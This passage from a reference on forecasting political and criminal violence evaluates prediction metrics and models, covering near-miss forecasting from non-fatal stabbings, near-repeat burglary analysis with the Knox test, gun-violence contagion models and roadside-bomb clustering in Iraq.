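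False alarms are also hard to assess, because some of them come from good forecasts. An incident with a true 30% risk of death ends without one 70% of the time. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), on forecasting armed conflict in Africa, describes false alarms from its model in north-eastern Nigeria as the jihadist group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. The retreat proved temporary and the long-term risk had never gone away, so resources sent there might not have been wasted. But anyone can defend a bad model by saying that the danger was real and the outcome was lucky. Distinguishing a bad model from an unlucky one requires testing it over many forecasts.

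### What an adequate test would report

The easiest improvement would be to publish the four counts in the table for Models A and B, for every value of k. These form a confusion table, from which anyone could calculate precision, recall and net benefit. They would also show whether accuracy levelled off at 86% because the model had stopped giving alarms. Other researchers also rely on accuracy, as Pakalapati and Davis do. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers.

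The test should also compare the model with simple rules other than always forecasting "no deaths". One rule would forecast the same outcome as the last incident in the same city. Another could use the "armed" tag that ACLED gives to demonstrations where anyone carried a firearm, whether or not they used it. If that tag predicted deaths at demonstrations better than place and date did, a planner who expected armed groups would have little need for the nearest-neighbour model.

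Comparing a model with a simple rule can also show whether its score is high only because some places are more violent than others. Krieg and colleagues wanted to predict on which days, and in which states, a terrorist attack would occur. They imagined a rule that forecast an attack every day in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, and nowhere else. The rule is useless for choosing a day, yet it scored 0.733 on AUROC, a common measure of the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Krieg and colleagues therefore tested each state separately, and their best model scored at least 0.667 in four of those five states.

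The nearest-neighbour model would fail a test of that kind in most cities. The target date drops out of its distance formula, so all test incidents at the same central point get the same forecast. In a city like Houston, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, so any skill it has must come from distinguishing between places.

Probabilities would be more useful than yes-or-no answers, and the model could provide them without new data. If 5 of the 31 nearest incidents were fatal, the model could report a 16% risk instead of "no deaths", and each commander could apply a suitable threshold. Researchers would then have to check calibration: about 16% of the incidents given a 16% risk should prove fatal. This is not guaranteed, because the nearest incidents may come from distant cities or an unusual year.

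The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a death and 0 for none, so lower is better. If 11% of the incidents were fatal, a forecaster who gave every incident that base rate would score about 0.098. Yes-or-no forecasts with 86% accuracy score 0.14. The constant forecast would therefore score better, even though it can't distinguish one incident from another.

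Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for medical models and recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event. They advise against relying on F1, an average of precision and recall, because a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones, and because F1 does not properly reflect the consequences of errors. They also reject the common claim that AUROC misleads when events are rare. Their defence holds for AUROC as a measure of ranking, but Krieg's five-state rule shows that, for a political violence model, AUROC should be reported for each place as well as for the whole country.

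The test should also use the rolling window described earlier, so that each forecast draws on the records a police department would have had at the time. Pakalapati and Davis compared sixteen values of k on the test incidents, so the best of the sixteen scores is likely to be slightly too high. Choosing k on incidents from late 2022 would have avoided this.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) shows how such a test could work for another rare event. It uses ACLED data to forecast whether deaths in a conflict will rise more than 30% above their recent level within two weeks. In each of five countries, the system trains on the earliest 60% of cases and is tested on the latest 40%. The paper reports that 21% of the 310 test cases were escalations, so always predicting no escalation would be 79% accurate. It then tests the same system, unchanged, on 300 cases from 12 other countries. An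 American equivalent would report results separately for counties with no earlier incidents, where all of the model's nearest neighbours come from other counties.

A department that cannot agree on how serious a false alarm is could instead decide how many it will tolerate. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) does this for financial markets. It uses one set of data to set an alarm threshold that should produce a chosen number of false alarms per year for each security, such as a share, and then applies the threshold unchanged to later data. With a target of half a false alarm a year, one of its models caught 11.5% of the episodes it was meant to detect. It caught 24.1% with a target of one and 42.5% with a target of two. The actual numbers of false alarms were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, so the targets were met only approximately. Police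 chiefs could use a similar table to weigh false alarms against detections and choose a target, without knowing any statistics.

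## Can earlier non-fatal attacks show where someone will be killed?

An attack's place and date leave out much of what decides whether it kills someone, such as the weapon, the target, the speed of medical help and luck. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) covers 37,092 attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2011. Nearly half killed nobody, and the 3.5% that killed 21 people or more caused half of all the deaths.

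### What makes an attack deadly

ACLED's event types differ greatly in their death tolls. In Ethiopia between 1997 and 2024, armed clashes killed 8.8 people on average, attacks on civilians 5.2 and violent demonstrations 2.1, according to *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia*. These averages are a poor guide to whether an event will kill anyone, because a few massacres can raise them, and one Ethiopian event killed 1,172 people. In the paper's statistical model, air strikes, shelling and attacks were the most likely to kill someone, and events involving protesters or rioters were much less likely to.

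Attacks don't always kill the most people in the places where they are most often fatal. Egbon, Belachew and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Violent event-related fatality patterns in Ethiopia* that in five of the country's 13 regions, a violent event had more than a 70% chance of killing someone. Tigray was not one of the five, but it had the highest chance of an event with more than 20 deaths, at 56%.

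Both models combine event type with place, year and season, so they do not show how well event type alone would predict deaths. ACLED also assigns the type after the event, so a forecaster has less information than the records contain. A police planner knows that a demonstration is coming, but not whether it will turn into a riot or whether a gunman will attack it.

*Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* reports 2.45 deaths for every person wounded in such attacks, a higher ratio than for guns or explosives. This does not mean that a knife attack is more likely to kill. A bomb that kills five people and wounds 50 has a ratio of 0.1, and minor stabbings may never enter a terrorism database. Among ordinary knife assaults in London in 2016–17, about one stabbing in 66 was fatal.

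Medical care probably explains part of the difference between places. *Civilian outcomes in international terror attacks*, a review of 114 articles by Lewis, Worley and Rosen, found that casualties in low- and middle-income countries were more than twice as likely to die, though the attacks there may also have been more severe. In *Terror-related injuries in Somalia*, 11.6% of 2,426 hospital patients died, and gunshot victims were more likely to die on their first day in hospital than people hurt in explosions. A planner who expects firearms therefore has a particular reason to arrange fast transport.

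### Knife attacks in London

If whether an attack is fatal often depends on luck and medical care, non-fatal attacks may show where people will later be killed. Aviation safety investigators have long used similar reasoning. Fatal crashes are too rare to teach them much, so they also study near misses, in which two aircraft almost collide. The equivalent in policing is an attack that injures someone but kills no one.

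Massey et al. (2019), in *Forecasting Knife Homicide Risk from Prior Knife Assaults in 4835 Local Areas*, tested whether non-fatal stabbings in London could show where later knife killings would happen, using small census areas with about 1,700 residents each. A map of past killings would have been little help, because the 590 knife killings in the ten years to 2018 occurred in 523 different areas, and no area had more than one in 2017–18, the year they tried to forecast. Non-fatal stabbings were far more common, but police records had no code for them, so the researchers read through crime reports by hand and located 3,506 in the year to March 2017. They compared these with the 97 knife killings of the following year whose location was known.

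| Non-fatal stabbings in 2016–17 | Areas with a knife killing in 2017–18 | All areas in this group | Share with a killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2,787 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 28 | 1,258 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 454 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 7 | 186 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 74 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 35 | 8.6% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 41 | 14.6% |

The risk of a knife killing in the 41 areas with the most stabbings was 13.6 times the risk in areas with no stabbings. Massey et al. say 15 times because they round the two percentages first. But the absolute risk was still low. On any one day, the chance of a knife killing in each of the 41 areas was about one in 2,500, and 35 of them had no killing.

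The choice of how many areas to flag involves the trade-off between precision and recall:

| Areas flagged | Number | Killings in them, out of 97 | False alarms | Areas flagged per killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more stabbings | 41 | 6 | 35 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 76 | 9 | 67 | 8 |
| 2 or more | 790 | 39 | 751 | 20 |
| 1 or more | 2,048 | 67 | 1,981 | 31 |
| All of London | 4,835 | 97 | 4,738 | 50 |

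Police who concentrated on the 41 worst areas could have prevented six killings at most. To reach two-thirds of the killings, they would have needed to cover 42% of London's areas. The other 30 killings took place in the 2,787 areas with no recorded stabbing the year before, because even a low risk produces many deaths across that many areas. Massey et al. suggest giving every area some preventive policing, and more to those at higher risk. Harinam and Sherman, in *Targeting Knife-Enabled Homicides for Preventive Policing*, later used the same tables to study how police could divide their resources this way.

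The London paper's abstract states that 69% of the killings occurred in 1.4% of areas, which makes the forecast look much more precise than it was. Those are the 67 areas that had both a stabbing in the first year and a killing in the second, so nobody could have identified them in advance. The forecast flagged 2,048 areas.

The 14.6% is also uncertain because it comes from only six killings. Massey et al. argue that they need no significance test because their data cover the whole city. That would be fair if they were only describing 2017–18, but a forecast is about other years. If 2017–18 was typical, the true risk in such areas could plausibly be between 7% and 28%. It may not have been typical, because knife killings in London doubled that year, from 50 to 100.

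### More attacks or deadlier attacks?

The more dangerous areas of London seem to have had more killings because they had more stabbings, not because each stabbing was more likely to kill. Areas with a single stabbing had 2.2 killings in the second year for every 100 stabbings in the first, while areas with six or more had 1.9. The comparison is rough because it sets one year's killings against the previous year's stabbings.

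The near-miss method therefore seems to forecast mainly P(incident) in the formula at the start of this reference, while the nearest-neighbour model is meant to forecast P(death | incident). Five non-fatal stabbings in an area raise its risk in the London method, but five non-fatal incidents near a target count as five votes for "no deaths" in the nearest-neighbour model. Both can be right, since each attack in a violent area may be unlikely to kill even if the area is quite likely to have a killing within a year. A planner would be seriously mistaken to take "no deaths" to mean that a city is safe.

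### Crashes in Toronto and shootings in Boston

*Targeting Fatal Traffic Collision Risk from Prior Non-Fatal Collisions in Toronto* (Bavcevic and Harinam, 2020) applied the London method to road deaths in Canada. The study divided Toronto into 1,403 hexagons and used 1,482 non-fatal collisions from 2008 to 2011 to forecast the 44 fatal collisions of 2012. Hexagons with six or more earlier collisions had a 15% risk of a fatal collision, compared with 1.7% for those with none. Flagging every hexagon with at least two earlier collisions would have covered a quarter of the city and half of the fatal collisions. Part of this success is trivial, because some hexagons probably contain only parkland or water, where cars cannot crash.

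Bavcevic and Harinam also tested whether non-fatal collisions forecast better only because there are more of them, by comparing 150 non-fatal collisions, 150 fatal ones and 150 random points. The success rates were 25%, 18% and 14%, which correspond to 11, 8 and 6 of the 44 fatal crashes. The advantage of non-fatal over fatal collisions thus appears to be three crashes. Their abundance may matter more in practice, since 150 non-fatal collisions accumulated in three months, while 150 fatal ones took years.

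Shootings in Boston also recur at the same places. Shareef, Gause and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial de-concentration of fatal and nonfatal firearm violence in Boston, MA, 2007–2021*, matched 3,341 shootings to street segments and junctions and found that 56.3% happened at repeat locations. If a shooting had been equally likely at each of the 31,152 places, the figure would have been about 10%.

However, a "repeat location" is one with another shooting at any time in the period, earlier or later, so the first shooting at each of these locations counts as a repeat even though no earlier one could have given a warning. Each repeat location had at least two shootings, so between 28% and 56% of all shootings followed an earlier one at the same spot. The result also combines fatal and non-fatal shootings, so it does not show that non-fatal shootings mark the places of later deaths.

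The concentration is also weakening. The repeat share fell from 57.6% in 2007 to 46.9% in 2021 according to the paper's text, and from 62% to 55% according to its abstract. Shareef and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including successful prevention at the worst places, gentrification, and social media that lets people find their rivals anywhere in the city. A map of past shootings may therefore become less useful over time.

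### Near misses in political violence

The London method used near misses that closely resembled the killings. Massey et al. counted only stabbings and left out threats, robberies at knifepoint and the carrying of knives. A count of all non-fatal political incidents would be much less specific. Multnomah County would rank first because of the Portland protests, even though breaking windows bears little resemblance to a mass shooting.

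A better test would count only acts that could easily have killed someone, such as shots fired at a crowd or a car driven into a march. An analyst could find these in ACLED's notes, though there might be too few to map. Because ACLED represents most cities by a single central point, the method could compare Houston with Dallas but could not find the dangerous parts of either city.

### Shrinking gaps between fatal attacks

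Some researchers have looked for a pattern in the timing of fatal attacks. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied the days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They described the gaps between these days with the formula

τ(n) = τ(1) × n^(−b)

where τ(1) is the first gap in days, τ(n) is the nth gap and b sets how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the 25th is 20.

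The proposed explanation is an arms race in which insurgents adapt faster than a large army. The insurgents' lead rises and falls as if by coin tosses, so its typical size after n steps grows with the square root of n. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, b should be around 0.5, and the measured values were spread around that number.

In Afghanistan, provinces with a longer first gap also had a larger b. The best fit was

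b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ(1) − 1.25

so the first gap alone gives a forecast of all the later ones. Combining the two formulas shows what this means: whatever the first gap, the thirteenth comes out at about 24 days. A province that starts slowly has to speed up to get there, and one that starts with a gap of ten days has to slow down. Some of this could happen without any arms race, because after an unusually long first gap the next ones will usually be shorter.

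Johnson and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one province, fitting the second formula to the others and forecasting the missing one. The forecasts for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah were close over several years, and the worst forecast for any other province still had the right order of magnitude. The test is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the other provinces' data came from the same years. It also covers only provinces where the violence continued, and about half the provinces had too few fatal days for the method. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge.

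The formula does not use non-fatal attacks, which Johnson and colleagues left out because they happened almost every day. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objects that this discards nearly all the evidence. The data on roadside bombs in Afghanistan included 440 fatal attacks, while coalition forces knew of at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or been found.

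In the version published in *Science*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) extend the pattern to terrorist groups worldwide. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar acceleration among 910 groups but attributed it to recruitment, with each attack attracting members who form new cells that plan attacks in parallel. The average gap between attacks shrank in proportion to the number of attacks, so the tenth gap was about a tenth as long as the first. Deaths per attack did not rise with a group's size or experience, and a new group's first fatal attack was as likely to kill many people as an old group's hundredth.

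Martens and colleagues found a rise in deaths per attack only before attacks that killed 21 people or more. The rise was small. In their fitted curve, the average fell by about a third of a death after one such attack, then returned to roughly its starting level before the next. Groups that never committed an attack of that size showed no such pattern, but nobody can know in advance which groups those will be.

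These patterns may not hold for isolated attackers. The formula needs at least two fatal attacks by the same side to make a forecast, and police usually kill or arrest a lone gunman after the first. A lone attacker also has no organisation that could recruit members or learn from the attack. This matters in the United States, where people who belong to no formal organisation commit most political violence, according to an article by Kleinfeld quoted in *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States*. The patterns could still apply to a militia that carried out a series of attacks.

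Records for whole cities combine attacks by different groups and individuals, and they show a different pattern from the records of a single group. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports that the gaps between attacks in a city are random and "memoryless", meaning that the chance of an attack next month is the same whether the last one was yesterday or a year ago. The average rate still differs from city to city, so past attacks can help to show where the next one is likely, even if their timing does not help to predict its date.

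## Why might one crime raise the risk of another nearby?

The timing of past burglaries helps to predict the next one, unlike the timing of past terrorist attacks in cities. After a break-in, other homes nearby face a higher risk for a few weeks or months. Criminologists call a second burglary close by a near repeat, to distinguish it from a repeat burglary of the same home. *Space–Time Patterns of Risk* (Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues, 2007) traces the term "near repeat" to Morgan's *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb* (2000).

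Townsley, Homel and Chaseling (2003), in *Infectious Burglaries*, tested the idea on 34 months of police records from a high-crime part of Brisbane, using methods from the study of infectious diseases. They found near repeats mainly in suburbs with similar houses. Haberman and Ratcliffe (2012), in *The predictive policing challenges of near repeat armed street robberies*, report that the effect in Brisbane extended 200 metres and lasted two months. In Merseyside, in north-west England, Shane Johnson and Kate Bowers found a similar pattern in 2004, extending up to 400 metres and lasting up to two months. Bowers, Johnson and Pease (2004), in *Prospective Hot-Spotting*, objected that existing crime maps showed only where crimes had already happened, and set out to map where the risk had just risen.

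Researchers have since found near repeats in street robbery, vehicle theft, shootings and insurgent attacks, according to *Near repeat analysis*, a guide on the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe's website.

### A raised risk or a risky place?

One explanation, which criminologists call a boost, is that the first crime itself raises the risk of another. A burglar who has broken into one house knows the access routes and has a good idea of the layout next door. That knowledge is equally useful along the whole street if the houses are all alike, but if they differ, the burglar has a reason to return to the best one. In one set of interviews cited by Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues, 76% of burglars had returned to some houses between two and five times. For shootings, the usual explanation is retaliation by the victim or the victim's relatives or friends.

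The other explanation, which criminologists call a flag, is that some places are always riskier. A house with poor locks or a corner where people sell drugs attracts crime repeatedly, and the first crime is only a sign of a risk that was already there. Morgan found evidence of both explanations in Perth. Police can respond to a boost by patrolling near the recent crime for a short time, but a flagged place needs better locks or lighting, because the risk will remain if patrols leave after two weeks.

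A boost should make the risk jump after a crime and then fall back to its old level, whereas at a flagged place the risk should be high before the crime and stay high afterwards. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because records can show a fading risk even when no crime affects any other.

Suppose 100 homes each have a 10% chance of a burglary every month, and another 900 have a 1% chance. In a typical month, burglars hit 10 of the risky homes and 9 of the safer ones. The next month, those 19 homes have an average risk of 5.7%, three times the average for all homes. After a year, most of the 10 risky homes have been burgled again, so the homes that haven't been are mostly safer ones, with an average monthly risk of about 3.4%. An analyst who studied the time until the next burglary would see the risk fall by about 40%, although no home's risk had changed.

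Counting every later burglary, not just the next one, removes this illusion, because the 19 homes together keep an average risk of 5.7%. This count does not help if a place's risk changes for an outside reason. If a street's lamps fail for two months, burglaries there may cluster in those months without any of them causing another.

Shane Johnson tried to separate the explanations in 2008 by simulating burglaries of virtual homes with different fixed risks. The simulations that included a boost in risk after each burglary matched real records much better than those without one. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), Reinhart and Greenhouse accept that such work can tell particular simulations apart, but argue that the boost and the fixed differences in risk remain entangled in general. They simulated crimes with a known boost and two risk factors that varied from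 place to place, then estimated the boost with one factor left out. On average, the estimated number of further crimes triggered by each crime was too high by 0.18, and the effect appeared to last 70% too long.

Another of their simulations produced the reverse mistake. Crimes spilled over from a risky square into the ring around it, and an analysis that left out near repeats wrongly identified a feature of the ring as a cause of crime. No police force can measure everything that makes a street risky, so published estimates of near-repeat effects are probably too large more often than too small.

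### The Knox test

The usual way to look for near repeats is the Knox test, which the epidemiologist E. G. Knox devised in 1964 to find signs of contagion in childhood leukaemia. The table shows five fictional burglaries on one long road, with their original dates and one random reshuffling of those dates.

| Burglary | Position on the road | Real date | Date after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
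| A | 0 m | Day 1 | Day 40 |
| B | 100 m | Day 6 | Day 90 |
| C | 1,000 m | Day 40 | Day 1 |
| D | 1,100 m | Day 48 | Day 48 |
| E | 2,500 m | Day 90 | Day 6 |

1. Compare every burglary with every other. With n burglaries there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five burglaries make 10.
2. Count the pairs that are close in both place and time, here within 200 metres and 14 days. There are two, A–B and C–D.
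3. Shuffle the dates among the locations and count again. The shuffle in the table leaves no close pairs.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and compare the real count with the shuffled ones.

With only five burglaries, all 120 orders of the dates can be checked. Eighty give no close pairs, 32 give one and 8 give two, for an average of 0.4. The observed number is two, so the ratio of observed to expected pairs is 2/0.4, or 5. But a high ratio from so few events can easily be luck. Chance alone would produce two close pairs in 8 of 120 cases, or 6.7%, which misses the usual 5% standard for significance.

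For real data, a computer typically makes 999 random shuffles. Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues did this for 2,545 burglaries in Wirral, part of Merseyside. They found 366 pairs of burglaries within 100 metres and 14 days of each other. The median across the shuffles was 296, and none produced as many as 366. The ratio of 1.24 means there were 24% more close pairs than expected by chance.

The shuffle does not change the number of burglaries at each location or on each date, so neither a street that is always dangerous nor a citywide rise in burglaries in December can produce a high ratio by itself. But the test cannot distinguish a boost from a temporary local cause, such as the broken street lamps.

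### Why a significant ratio is not yet a forecast

A ratio of 1.24 means that a home near a burglary has a 24% higher risk than usual, not a 24% chance of being next. The average home in Wirral had about a one in 1,370 chance of a burglary in any two weeks, and raising that by 24% gives about one in 1,100. Homes near a burglary probably start from a higher risk than the average, but the chance for any single home is still tiny.

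The figures look better for a whole area. Each burglary had on average 0.14 later ones within 100 metres and 14 days, or 366 pairs in total. If police had guarded the area around every burglary for two weeks, they would have been present for about one later burglary per seven areas. But the shuffles gave 296 pairs, so about four-fifths of those later burglaries would be expected even without a near-repeat effect. A map of the most-burgled streets might have led police to many of the same places.

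*Examining the extent to which repeat and near repeat patterns can prevent crime* (2018) compared burglaries in four areas of New Zealand with maps of hotspots, the places where burglary is most concentrated. At least half of the repeats and near repeats were outside the hotspots, so recent burglaries can help identify places at risk that a hotspot map misses.

The number of pairs also gives little idea of how many separate warnings police would get. Ten burglaries on one block within a fortnight would make 45 close pairs, almost two-thirds of Wirral's 70 extra pairs. Davies and Marchione (2015), in *Event Networks and the Identification of Crime Pattern Motifs*, point out that the same number of pairs can come from many isolated pairs or from a few larger groups. They found that incidents in their data on urban burglary and piracy at sea tended to occur in larger groups, not just in pairs.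 This could help police, because two burglaries close together might be a better warning than one.

Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a large city can have a highly significant ratio that is too small to be useful. *Discovering spatial interaction patterns of near repeat crime by spatial association rules mining* (He, Tao and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that similarly concluded that significant clustering is not always a problem police can act on.

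### Counting neighbours instead of metres

The Knox test requires the analyst to decide what counts as close. A distance of 200 metres may take in hundreds of homes in a city centre and none in the countryside. In 1996 Geoffrey Jacquez proposed a test that uses nearest neighbours instead. For each event, the analyst lists the k nearest events in space and the k nearest in time, then counts how many appear on both lists. Shuffling the dates, as in the Knox test, shows how many matches to expect by chance.

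In the fictional example with k = 1, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours in both space and time, and so are C and D. E's nearest neighbour is D in both. All five burglaries therefore have a match, compared with an average of 1.25 matches over all shuffles. Only 2 of the 120 orders (1.7%) give five matches, so the same data that narrowly failed the Knox test pass this one.

The reason is the match between E and D, which are 1,400 metres and 42 days apart. Counting this match makes sense if burglars tend to pick the next available target, however far away it is, but not if they return because they know a particular street. Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues note that Jacquez's test treats physical distance as irrelevant, and they did not use it because they wanted to study how housing density affected the pattern.

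The test shows whether events that are neighbours in space also tend to be neighbours in time. It does not check the premise of Pakalapati and Davis's similarly named model, which is that neighbouring events have the same outcome, fatal or non-fatal. Political incidents could cluster strongly even if the deaths among them were scattered at random.

### Burglary in ten areas

Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues ran the Knox test on burglaries in two areas in each of five countries, leaving out repeat burglaries of the same home. The table gives the distance and time over which they found a raised risk, with the areas ordered by number of burglaries in the data.

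| Area | Burglaries | Homes per km² | Distance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, US | 8,079 | 1,780 | 200 m | 8 weeks |
| The Hague, Netherlands | 7,388 | 3,316 | 600 m | 4 weeks |
| Canberra, Australia | 4,992 | 182 | 1,200 m | 4 weeks |
| Auckland, New Zealand | 3,556 | 494 | 200 m | 2 weeks |
| Beenleigh, Australia | 3,082 | 257 | 600 m | 2 weeks |
| Wirral, UK | 2,545 | 523 | 500 m | 2 weeks |
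| Palmerston North, New Zealand | 1,507 | 24 | 400 m | 2 weeks |
| Bournemouth, UK | 1,271 | 1,536 | 300 m | 2 weeks |
| Pompano Beach, US | 974 | 836 | 200 m | 2 weeks |
| Zoetermeer, Netherlands | 951 | 1,286 | 600 m | 2 weeks |

Every area had a raised risk for at least 200 metres and two weeks, and the ratio was always highest for pairs within 100 metres and two weeks of each other. This is strong evidence that near repeats are common, since the areas differ greatly in layout, transport and policing.

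The evidence on how long the risk lasts is weaker. The three areas where the risk seemed to last longer than two weeks are also the three with the most burglaries. The durations come from significance tests, which can detect weaker effects in larger datasets, so burglars in Bournemouth may return over as long a period as those in The Hague.

Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues expected the effect to reach further where homes are more spread out. This was true in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, but the two American areas had the same range as each other, as did the two Dutch areas. The areas with the highest ratios in the first two weeks also did not consistently have the highest ratios later, so a police force cannot assume that the risk will fade at the rate measured somewhere else.

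### Shootings in Philadelphia

In *Near-Repeat Patterns in Philadelphia Shootings*, Ratcliffe and Rengert (2008) applied the same test to the 1,922 incidents in which a bullet hit someone in the 13 months from September 2004. They counted 109 pairs less than 14 days and 400 feet (about 120 metres, or one city block) apart, about a third more than the average of 81.5 in the shuffles. The previous 13 months also had a significant excess of such pairs. Neither period had a significant excess for the next block out, or for the same block in the third and fourth weeks.

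Ratcliffe and Rengert suggest retaliation, coercion and escalation as causes. Local detectives told them that revenge often takes time, because the victim first has to leave hospital or recover enough to tell friends who fired. This is plausible, but the test used only the dates and places of shootings, so it cannot show why the second shooting happened.

The excess is also small, at 27 or 28 pairs in 13 months, or one for every 70 shootings. During this period the police were running a programme called Priority Corners, which sent extra officers to places where they expected retaliation. Ratcliffe and Rengert estimate that such a programme could have prevented at most 157 of the nearly 2,000 shootings, even with a wider zone of two blocks. They reached this number by halving the 315 pairs in that zone. The maximum may be higher, since each pair has a second shooting that could be prevented,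 though one shooting can belong to several pairs.

About 17% of all shootings over the 26 months were the first in a near-repeat pair. This share was often highest in parts of the city that did not have the most shootings. Police choosing which shootings to respond to would therefore need more than a map of total gun violence.

### Does gun violence spread or merely cluster?

In Washington, DC, microphones across much of the city record gunfire whether or not anyone reports it. In *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, Loeffler and Flaxman (2016) fitted a self-exciting model to these records for 2010 to 2012. The model has a background rate that varies by place and date, and each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further gunfire nearby. They attributed only 13% of shootings to earlier ones, typically within 126 metres and 10 minutes. Such close timing and spacing looks more like a single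 gunfight than a feud, and it leaves police almost no time to prevent the next shot.

The Knox test on the same data was significant both for a window of 134 metres and 11 minutes and for one of 2 kilometres and 14 days. The wider window includes all the pairs from the narrower one, so its significant result does not show that the risk stays high for two weeks. The excess in Philadelphia could likewise come mostly from the first few days.

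Loeffler and Flaxman also argue that gunfire concentrated on weekend nights in dangerous neighbourhoods would look like contagion in such tests. This is not quite right for a Knox test with shuffled dates, because shuffling preserves both the dangerous places and the busy nights. The test would wrongly indicate contagion if different neighbourhoods had their worst periods at different times.

Their model can make a similar mistake. They left out the days around New Year and the Fourth of July, when many people fire guns into the air to celebrate. Including those days raised the estimated number of further shootings per shooting from 0.13 to 0.43, even though people who fire at midnight on New Year's Eve mostly do so because it is midnight, not because others are firing.

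The Washington result is compatible with the one from Philadelphia. The microphones picked up 6,668 bursts of gunfire in 2011, while police recorded 577 assaults with firearms. If people mainly take revenge for injuries, retaliation could be common among shootings with victims but almost undetectable among all gunfire.

Results from Chicago point to slower and stronger effects. Loeffler later presented preliminary figures for 2016 to 2018 in which the same kind of model attributed 76% of events to earlier ones, over about 320 metres and 72 days. Green, Horel and Papachristos followed social ties instead of distance. According to Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*, they attributed 63% of shootings in a network of 138,000 people over eight years to social contagion. The victims were shot on average 125 days after the person most responsible for exposing them to gun violence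 was shot. If shootings spread mainly between people who know each other, distance will be a poor guide to the next victim, who may live on the other side of the city.

The largest estimate comes from *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (Ko, Zhang and Holbrook, 2026), which fits a self-exciting model to 412,376 gun incidents across the United States between 2014 and 2024. In the model, each incident leads to an average of 1.15 more, about 2 kilometres away and after an average of 75.8 weeks. Taken literally, this means that gun violence would grow by roughly 10% a year without limit, but the rate of firearm homicides fell by about a third between 2021 and 2025, according to *Enhancing Gun Violence Surveillance with Endemic-Epidemic Modeling* (2026).

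The estimate is high probably because the model's background rate changes over time but is the same everywhere in the country. In this model, Chicago can therefore have more shootings than rural Nebraska only if shootings cause more shootings. In Reinhart and Greenhouse's simulations of such cases, the estimated boost is too large and lasts too long. Ko and colleagues write that they "cannot fully trust" the result because they have not compared their model with others.

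Evidence that connects particular shootings would be more convincing than another model of dates and places. De Biasi, Rojek and McGarrell used ballistic records from more than 5,400 shootings in Detroit, which can show that the same gun was fired in two incidents. According to LeadsOnline, a company that sells investigation software to police, they found that people, guns and places jointly shape the pattern. A shared gun is a much stronger link between two shootings than proximity alone, though it doesn't prove retaliation, since guns change hands.

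For mass killings, the proposed mechanism is imitation of attacks reported in the news. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026) summarises the conflicting evidence. Towers and colleagues found that mass killings cluster in time, while Lankford and Tomek, using a different definition and model, found no clustering beyond chance. Another study found that shootings increase media coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Even if some attackers do imitate others, the next attack could happen anywhere in the country, so a search for near repeats would miss it.

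## Does political violence repeat nearby?

Organised groups often strike again close to a recent attack. START, the University of Maryland research consortium that compiles the Global Terrorism Database, describes terrorism as rare and hard to predict but likely to recur in the same place once it begins. Estimates of how near and how soon range from 1 kilometre and two days to 20 kilometres and ten weeks. Almost all come from wars and long campaigns outside the United States.

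### Roadside bombs in Iraq

In *Space Time Dynamics of Insurgent Activity in Iraq*, Townsley, Johnson and Ratcliffe (2008) applied the Knox test from burglary research to the insurgency against the American occupation. Their records listed 2,168 incidents between 4 February and 30 April 2004, of which they used only the 916 labelled as improvised explosive devices, typically roadside bombs. They compared the real pattern with 999 random reshufflings of the dates.

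There were more close pairs of bombs than chance would produce, whether distance was measured in steps of 250 metres, 1 kilometre or 10 kilometres. The added risk was highest within 1 kilometre and two days. The analysis excluded pairs of bombs on the same day, so the result does not simply reflect several bombs planted in one operation. It also excluded pairs at exactly the same spot, which police patrols would want to know about.

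Townsley and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because insurgents work from hidden stores of explosives. Carrying a bomb a long way raises the risk of capture, while planting it next to the store could give the store away. A cell may therefore attack several times in a small area and move on before troops can respond. They could not confirm this with their data, and they accept that sectarian conflict or troop movements might explain the pattern instead.

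The dates are a particular reason for doubt, because in early April 2004 the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia, rose against the occupation in Baghdad's Sadr City and several other places. A few weeks of heavy fighting in certain districts would produce many close pairs even if no bomb made another more likely.

The timing may matter more to a commander than the cause. If the added risk lasts two days, a local response can end after a few days, and residents need to be especially watchful only for that long. Townsley and colleagues also found the pattern at a finer scale, but withheld those results so that insurgents could not adapt to them.

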